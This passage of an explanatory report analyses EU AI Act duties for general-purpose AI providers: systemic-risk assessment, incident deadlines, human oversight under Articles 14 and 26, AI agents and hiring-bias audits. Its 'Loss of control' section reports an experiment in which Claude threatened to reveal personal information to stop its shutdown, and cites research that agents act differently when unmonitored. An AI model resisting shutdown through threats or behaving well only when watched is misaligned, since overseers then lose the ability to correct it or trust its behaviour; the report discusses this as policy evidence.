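On the other track, the company looks for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical sectors, discrimination, concentration of power, and illegal, violent, hateful or false content. They also include harm to mental health, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, animals and other non-human beings, economic security and democratic processes.

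The company has to treat a risk on this list as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain. A risk that is just as great with much weaker models is unlikely to meet the first condition. For each systemic risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The company then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. For cyber offence, its testers have to draw out at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in its scenarios could. They may need to give the model tools, fine-tune it or let it work for longer. They also need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal shows little about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. The Code suggests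 that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The final estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

**Deciding whether to proceed.** For each of the four mandatory risks, the company must first define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyber offence, one tier might be finding flaws in small programs and the next breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It can release the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to continuing development, and after release it can require the company to withdraw the model.

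A provider can add safeguards by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or giving vetted customers access first. These safeguards must withstand jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and fine-tuning by attackers, to the extent that the way the provider releases the model makes these attacks possible.

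The company's security must be good enough to stop, among others, a criminal group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also protect against insiders, which under the Code include AI models. The listed measures include a register of every stored copy of the parameters, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and isolated environments that prevent a model from copying itself out. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

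The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. As open models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exemption, but the legal duty in Article 55 has no such exemption.

**Reporting to the AI Office.** By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen input and output samples from each evaluation. It also describes how the company wants the model to behave, compares the risks with and without safeguards, and outlines development plans for the next six months. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

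A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it gives the AI Office an interim report with the main justification and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed results.

**Monitoring after release.** The company collects user feedback, looks for misuse and tracks incidents involving similar models. It must also give independent researchers free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against researchers who follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

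The company must update the Model Report if new evidence materially undermines the case for release. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. If the company upgrades a model in a way that undermines the original case for release, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the upgrade.

### Deadlines for incident reports

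The Code interprets "without undue delay" as fixed periods for a first report. Each period starts on the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
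| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose a provider learns on 1 October that someone has used its model to break into an electricity supplier's network. If the breach is serious, the provider must report it by 6 October. If the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption to the electricity supply, the deadline is 3 October. Exceptional circumstances can excuse a delay.

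The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The five-day category includes cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition does not mention. A company that discovered the theft of its model's parameters before anyone had misused them could argue that Article 55 did not yet require a report, but a signatory would have to report the theft within five days. Break-ins like those by AI models in 2026 could also fall into this category if they were serious enough.

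A model provider may not hear about harm that happens in another company's product. Signatories therefore must tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents, and must also check sources such as news reports, police reports and incident databases.

### What Annex XI adds to the documentation

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. It adds three items to the technical documentation for the authorities:

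- a detailed description of how the provider evaluated the model, with the results, the criteria and metrics, and its method for identifying limitations
- where applicable, a detailed description of adversarial testing by staff or outsiders, and of changes to the model such as fine-tuning
- where applicable, an explanation of how the software components fit together.

The Code adds a detailed description of the safety mitigations. Signatories provide this file on request, but they send the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked.

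Companies that build on the model receive neither the provider's framework nor its Model Report. A bank's software supplier, for example, might learn a lot from a test of how easily users can get the model to ignore its instructions, but would have to ask for the result under Article 53. Signatories publish summaries of both documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

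### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In the example, the company wrote the framework, set the tiers, judged the risks acceptable and reported on its own work. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise giving providers this much discretion and warn that it could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

The wording of the law leaves room for different interpretations. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. The Cambridge Commentary, a 2026 scholarly guide to Chapter V, sets out competing readings of each provision instead of arguing for one throughout. Christoph Winter, the Commentary's general editor, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most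 consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". For example, Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without specifying what is adequate.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of risk, but points out that they must fix their criteria in advance, so they can't quietly relax a limit when a valuable model exceeds it. This protection is limited because the Code lets companies update their frameworks. A company that changed a risk tier shortly before release would have to record the change, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office, but these requirements wouldn't necessarily prevent the change.

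The Code's main check on self-reporting is external evaluation. With two exceptions, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to running its own tests, and must give them enough access, information and time to do it properly.

A company can go without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of external evaluation in its Model Report.

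A company can also skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Code doesn't require proof of this, although the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes such a model as "already proven comparably safe". The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and have no reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even if nobody assessed it under the Code, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

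This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It should rarely cover a new flagship model, which a company normally releases because it is more capable. But the company decides whether the conditions apply, and the AI Office may learn the company's reasons only from the Model Report.

External evaluators can show that a company has underestimated what its model can do, but they do not decide where the tiers should be. The only outside check on the acceptance criteria is therefore the AI Office's review of the company's justification. The raw samples help because officials can compare them with the company's account and ask for more. The AI Office also needs staff who can tell a good justification from a poor one. In 2025 the chapter's chairs supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

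There is still a reasonable case for letting companies draft their own criteria, because experts do not agree on a measurable limit for risks such as loss of control, and a fixed list of forbidden capabilities could soon be out of date. These reasons are weaker support for letting each company choose its own level of acceptable harm, because most of the people who would bear a systemic risk are not its customers. The AI Office could compare the frameworks it receives and challenge the most permissive ones. Article 55 gives it grounds to do so, since every provider in the tier must mitigate systemic risks, whatever its framework permits.

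## Human oversight

Article 53 does not require model providers to arrange human oversight of their models. The Act places that duty on providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 14) and on deployers of those systems (Article 26). Both articles start to apply with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

A model provider can still come under Article 14 through its own products, because people can use a general chatbot for almost anything, including judging job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

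### What the system's provider must do

Article 14, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires the provider to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

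Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system built on another company's language model, and a loan officer reviews its recommendations. The system's provider must enable the loan officer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
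- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

If a credit-scoring system recommends refusing a self-employed applicant, for example, the loan officer needs to know that the system handles irregular incomes badly, see that income drove the score, and be able to approve the loan anyway. The requirement on automation bias is weaker than the others, because the provider must help officers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system but does not have to show that they resist it.

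Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, which describe the oversight measures, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. The bank must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months. As a bank, it can meet the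 monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

The bank remains free to organise its own staff. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A trained officer with full power to override the system could still have 300 recommendations to review by the end of the day. A regulator could argue that this oversight was ineffective, but it could not cite a numerical limit in the Act.

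### What only the model provider may know

A loan officer works with the finished AI system, but some of the information and controls needed to oversee it depend on the model inside it. The Act requires the model provider to supply only some of these.

| What the overseer needs | Does the Act require the model provider to supply it? | What the downstream provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Largely: Article 53 requires information on limitations, subject to trade secrets | Test the model itself |
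| Signs of how reliable an answer is | Not expressly | Measure error rates on its own cases |
| Logs | No: Article 12 requires the high-risk system to record events | Record what it sends to the model and receives back |
| A way to stop the system | No: Article 14 puts this on the system's provider | Cut the connection to the model |
| Notice of a new version | Not expressly: Article 53 requires up-to-date documentation | Ask for notice in the contract |

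It is hard to indicate how reliable a language model's output is, because a wrong figure can read as fluently as a correct one. Some models can output the probability of each word they produce, but this measures how likely the wording was, not whether the statement is true. A loan officer who mistook this probability for an applicant's chance of repaying could make worse decisions than one without it.

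The downstream provider can mostly handle logging and stopping itself, but both become harder when the model provider runs more of the product on its own servers. The downstream provider may then see the final answer but not the steps that led to it, and cutting the connection may not stop a task that is already running.

The lack of notice about changes seems to be the most serious gap. If a provider updates a hosted model, the credit-scoring system may begin to treat irregular incomes differently while the loan officer's training still describes the old behaviour. Up-to-date documentation does not help if the officer has no reason to check it.

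Article 25 requires a written agreement for high-risk AI systems. This agreement can cover everything in the table, so a downstream provider has good grounds to ask for advance notice of updates.

The Digital Omnibus made a related duty more specific. If a bank repurposes a general chatbot to assess loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted access for testing. This duty is clearer than anything in Article 53, but it applies to companies that supply systems, not those that supply only a model. It also does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one.

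### Do reviewers catch discriminatory advice?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first had about 500 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models to predict how applicants for jobs or loans would perform. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality.

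Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, seeing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group had no AI, one had a fair model and one had a generic model. The professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed both AI groups how much weight the model gave each characteristic.

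The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found that the professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair models removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic models led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

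This is awkward for Article 14, because the participants had much of what it requires: a warning about the system, an explanation of each recommendation and complete freedom to override it. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants tended towards algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and most would have earned more by following the AI completely. They overrode the fair models partly to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. Letting reviewers override a system can therefore introduce their own bias as well as correct the system's.

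The experiment gave the professionals little chance to show what a human reviewer can add, because they saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask about a gap in income or notice an error in a document. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. This matters for Article 26 because formal authority to do so is of limited use to a loan officer who believes the bank wants the system's recommendations followed.

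*No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The researchers asked people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. After exclusions, 528 participants had completed 1,526 screenings. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one was an unqualified candidate included to help hide the study's purpose.

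The first round had no AI advice. The other three had simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate level on the bias they measured in three real language models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, where "favoured" means picking more white than non-white candidates.

| AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
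|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the AI slightly when its bias was extreme, and hardly at all when it was moderate. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Some participants moved towards the AI's advice even though they rated it as poor.

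The results for moderate bias are the most worrying for Article 14. A reviewer who sees a handful of CVs cannot easily tell whether a recommendation reflects merit or a pattern across thousands of cases, and a reminder about automation bias does not give the reviewer that information. Detecting the pattern requires comparing outcomes between groups over many decisions, which a deployer could do as part of its monitoring under Article 26.

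The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. Training may therefore help, but this evidence is weak because the figure is only a trend in the paper, and no direct comparison between groups was statistically significant.

The two experiments had different results on how closely people follow AI. One possible reason is that the European participants were professionals with money at stake, while the American participants mostly had little hiring experience and were working against a short deadline. Neither study tested a system designed to comply with Article 14, with trained reviewers and a deployer that monitored the results, but they do show that giving a person the power to reject the AI's recommendations is not enough for effective oversight.

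### Is Article 14 worth having?

Critics of the present approach mostly want to add to human oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues argue that Article 14 needs "further operationalization" and that organisations should stop relying on individual reviewers. They recommend rules on when to override, recorded reasons for each override, feedback on whether past decisions were right, and regular checks of the results people and AI produce together. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an official summary of the study, warns that human oversight alone may even perpetuate discrimination. A company might take less care over a biased system because it expects a reviewer to catch the problems.

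Regulators and legislators continue to ask for more human involvement. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee the work AI increasingly handles, including routine back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* describes a proposal for human oversight of every decision that such a system makes or supports at work. The proposal would also let workers ask for an explanation and a review.

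Those rights point to a benefit that neither experiment measured. A refused applicant can ask a loan officer to reconsider, can present new facts, and can hold someone responsible for the answer. Wilson and colleagues also list accountability and reasoning that people can challenge among the reasons for keeping humans involved.

Defenders of Article 14 can also argue from its text, which is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and risk management. The experiments tested reviewers as almost the only protection against a biased system, whereas the Act uses them as one of several.

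On this evidence, Article 14 is worth keeping, but authorities should not accept a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is fair. A loan officer can correct a misread payslip, but detecting a bias that shifts a few decisions in every hundred requires testing before release and statistical analysis afterwards.

### Systems that take many steps

Article 14 is easiest to apply when a system gives one recommendation and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent instead plans a task and carries out a series of actions with tools such as email and databases, often without approval for each step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define agents but that its definition of an AI system covers them. One of the paper's examples is a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails.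 That use is on the high-risk list, so Article 14 will apply.

It is hard to decide which of an AI agent's steps a person should review. If a recruiter must approve every database search and calendar entry, the agent saves little time, and the recruiter may start approving steps without reading them. If the recruiter sees only the final shortlist, the agent may already have rejected the best candidate.

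A reviewer who checks one action at a time can also miss a problem that builds up over many actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. Someone who saw only one discount might have thought it was good customer service.

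Stopping an agent is more complicated than rejecting a recommendation. If a recruiter stops the agent halfway through, some candidates may already have rejection emails and others may have interviews booked. For the agent to halt in the "safe state" that Article 14 requires, the provider would have to plan for this, for instance by holding all outgoing messages until a person releases them.

A sensible design would require human approval for actions that affect people or are hard to undo, and let the agent do the rest while keeping a full log. Nannini and colleagues also stress enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the model. If the surrounding software blocks the agent from sending a rejection, the restriction holds even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

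One paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent may change how it works as it stores memories and responds to feedback, so the instructions its overseer learned from may no longer describe it. A provider could reduce the problem by limiting what the agent remembers and testing it regularly, but this would make the agent somewhat less useful.

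Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely on their own. That criticism is fair as far as practical guidance goes. In early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a working draft. But the Act requires oversight to match a system's autonomy. On a strict reading, a provider could have to make a recruitment agent less autonomous if nobody can supervise it properly.

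### Loss of control

A stop button is less useful if the model acts to prevent its use. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude was given access to a simulated company's emails, learned that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A downstream provider can limit what such a model can access, but usually cannot retrain it.

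The Act deals with human oversight indirectly, and only for models with systemic risk. Loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess.

Signatories to the Code must test what a model can do when it has tools and forms part of a larger system. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this could mean watching it pursue a goal over many steps rather than answer isolated questions. The Code also lists adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

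This assessment does not replace a loan officer's oversight. A model can remain fully under human control and still give unfair credit scores, and a signatory does not have to check whether a particular bank's staff would notice them. The signatory's test results could help a company building a recruitment agent decide which of the agent's actions need human approval, but the company does not automatically receive those results.

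Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise, which further weakens tests for loss of control. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A signatory that relies on monitoring to keep the risk of loss of control acceptable may therefore have to update its Model Report.

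## Nondiscrimination

No provision of the AI Act requires a general-purpose AI model to treat people equally. A model provider must describe any methods it used to find bias in its data, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must consider discrimination along with many other possible harms. The duties to find and reduce bias fall on companies that turn a model into a high-risk AI system. Human reviewers often fail to catch biased recommendations, so preventing discrimination depends heavily on what those companies do before they sell the product.

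### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law prohibited discrimination long before the AI Act, mainly through directives that the member states have written into national law.

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. If a screening tool scores the same CV lower under the name Fatima than under the name Julia, an employer that follows the scores may be discriminating directly, even if nobody intended it.

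*Indirect discrimination* means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A screening tool might have no data on applicants' sex but mark them down for gaps in employment. More women than men take long breaks to care for children, so the rule would disadvantage women. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A hospital might justify preferring surgeons who have operated recently, but a warehouse would struggle to justify preferring packers who have worked recently. Employers have far fewer defences for direct discrimination.

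At work, the directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They cover fewer of these grounds outside work. A bank may not refuse a loan because of an applicant's sex or ethnic origin, but protection against age discrimination in lending depends on national law.

The AI Act leaves these laws in place, and one of its recitals describes it as complementary to existing law on fundamental rights and employment. The Act is useful mainly because discrimination law usually applies after the harm has occurred. A rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination and present facts that suggest it before the employer has to prove otherwise, which is hard when she has seen only her own rejection. The Act requires some companies to look for bias before they sell a system. It does not redefine discrimination, and an employer that uses a compliant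 system can still lose a discrimination case.

The defendant is normally the employer or bank that made the decision, so a model provider is unlikely to appear in court. American courts are considering whether a software supplier can be a defendant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims over its screening software. The claims allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

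### Where the Act deals with bias

The table lists the main provisions. Those for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Provision | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | Model providers, unless the open-source exemption applies | Describe methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable |
| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights; report serious incidents |
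| Article 5 | Everyone | Do not sell or use systems that infer race, religion or sexual orientation from individuals' biometric data |
| Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Examine data for bias, and detect, prevent and mitigate it |
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Tell deployers, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups |
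| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning | Reduce the risk that biased output becomes new input |
| Articles 26 and 27 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Use representative input data, if they control it; in some cases, assess the impact on fundamental rights |

Annex XI is the only part of the Act that mentions bias in connection with every model that needs documentation, and its requirement is easy to meet. The provider must document its method for detecting bias but need not report the results. The annex sets no limit on acceptable bias and does not require the provider to correct any. For example, a provider could sample its training text, find nine male engineers for every female one, record the counting method and train on the text anyway, and it would still meet this requirement. Article 53 separately requires evaluation results, but it does not specify that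 any evaluation must measure bias.

Article 10 is much more demanding. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used and reflect the place and setting of its use. For example, a company selling a hiring tool in Poland could not rely only on the records of American applicants.

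Article 10 is mostly about data. It does not require a hiring tool to select men and women at the same rate, or to have the same error rate for both. A provider could examine its data carefully, take reasonable measures and still have a system with unequal results.

Article 10 is also hard to apply to a system built on someone else's model. The company that makes a hiring tool can examine the CVs it used for fine-tuning and testing, but not the trillions of words in the model's original training data. Under one reading of Article 10(6), a company that does no training of its own has to examine only its testing data. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that Article 10's bias assessment has force only when one company provides both the model and the system. It also points out that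 Article 9 covers only risks that the system's design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, and concludes that Article 9 would not cover a bias inside the model.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. A company can make design decisions such as choosing a different model, hiding names from it, or using it only to summarise CVs and not to rank them, but it has to know about the bias first. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national governments, the European Commission explained that a system's bias characteristics "are often driven by the model" underneath it.

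### Permission to use sensitive data

Checking whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin usually requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origins. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing this information because it belongs to the "special categories" of personal data, which also include religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can compare results for men and women without needing an exception to the prohibition.

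Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024), which uses a recruitment system as its example, found that this largely met earlier calls for a new exemption in data protection law. The Digital Omnibus moved the exception to the new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, to other AI systems and to models.

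A model provider may now "exceptionally" process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct a bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider puts technical limits on reusing the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
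3. It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not pass the data to anyone else or let them access it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition could prevent providers from using Article 4a for many tests of language models. A provider can invent applicants and give them names that suggest different ethnic origins, which involves no real person's data. If it can learn enough that way, it cannot use Article 4a. The ban on sharing seems to prevent a provider from sending the data to an outside auditor.

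Article 4a permits this work but expressly does not require it, so a model provider that never looks for bias has not breached it.

The Omnibus's recitals justify the wider exception on the ground that protecting people from bias is a "substantial public interest". They give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which may fall outside the high-risk list but could still shut some groups out of public services if it is biased. They also note that deployers can cause bias, and that providers need to start checking for it before the high-risk rules apply.

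In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the Commission's proposal in principle but objected to parts of the draft. The draft would have allowed processing that was "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate", and they wanted "strictly necessary". They asked for the exception to cover only sufficiently serious harms outside the high-risk category, and for examples in a recital. They also objected to the word "may", because it left unclear whether legislators meant to extend the duty to check for bias to everyone.

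The final text deals with most of this. It requires strict necessity throughout, lists the kinds of harm and gives an example. It also settles the meaning of "may", though it does so by ruling out a duty.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society organisations, objects to the exception itself, warning that Article 4a could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It considers pseudonymisation too weak because AI tools can identify people in supposedly protected data. It also argues that authorities are less likely to notice misuse in systems outside the high-risk category, since these escape most of the Act's requirements.

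The oversight objection is serious, though the EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities would still supervise such processing. For models, the risk may also be smaller than it looks, because a provider that processes sensitive data must meet six conditions and gets no legal benefit from doing so. Article 4a will probably help companies that already want to test for bias and give others little reason to start.

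### Two audits of hiring decisions

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models in the role of hiring manager. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, they invented four pairs of applicants, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. One had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, from lists that researchers had used in earlier experiments with human recruiters. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

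The table shows results for seven of the models. A positive gap means the model said yes more often to applicants with White names.

| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | −0.16, not statistically significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
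| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14, not statistically significant |

In most pairs, both applicants got the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with American employers found a somewhat smaller gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

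The reversal doesn't make the later models fair. EU discrimination law protects white and male applicants too, and choosing between identical CVs based on the name looks very much like direct discrimination, whichever group it favours. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave caused the shift. That is plausible, but the comparison over time relies on a single model from 2023. The names and jobs were also American, so a European employer would need its own test.

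The second audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found a bias in favour of men. It used 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, presenting the applicant as a man or a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Every version kept the same jobs, qualifications and skills, but the names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording changed, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, most of them older and including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each applicant, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

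Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference averaged $899. Part of the gap came from differences in wording, so another test used the same descriptions in both versions of 300 CVs. In that test, the name, title and pronouns alone raised the man's estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as an expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

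The lists of suggested jobs, by contrast, included management roles only slightly more often for men than for women. The recommendations described women as warmer and less assertive, but mostly because the models repeated the descriptions they had been given. A company that checked only the job lists might have concluded that its model was nearly neutral, while its customers used the same model to set starting pay.

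Together, the audits suggest that one model could select more women for interviews and then propose lower pay for them. The direction of bias can also differ between models given the same task. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored CVs with names lower than identical CVs without names, while others scored them higher.

Instructing a model to be fair may not help. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A downstream provider therefore needs to test its whole product with the instructions and documents that the product will use in practice.

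### Equal selection or equal error rates?

Any gap the audits found could count as a fault because the applicants in each comparison were equally qualified. Real groups of applicants often differ in how many people meet a job's requirements, perhaps because of unequal access to training. Two reasonable measures of fairness can then conflict.

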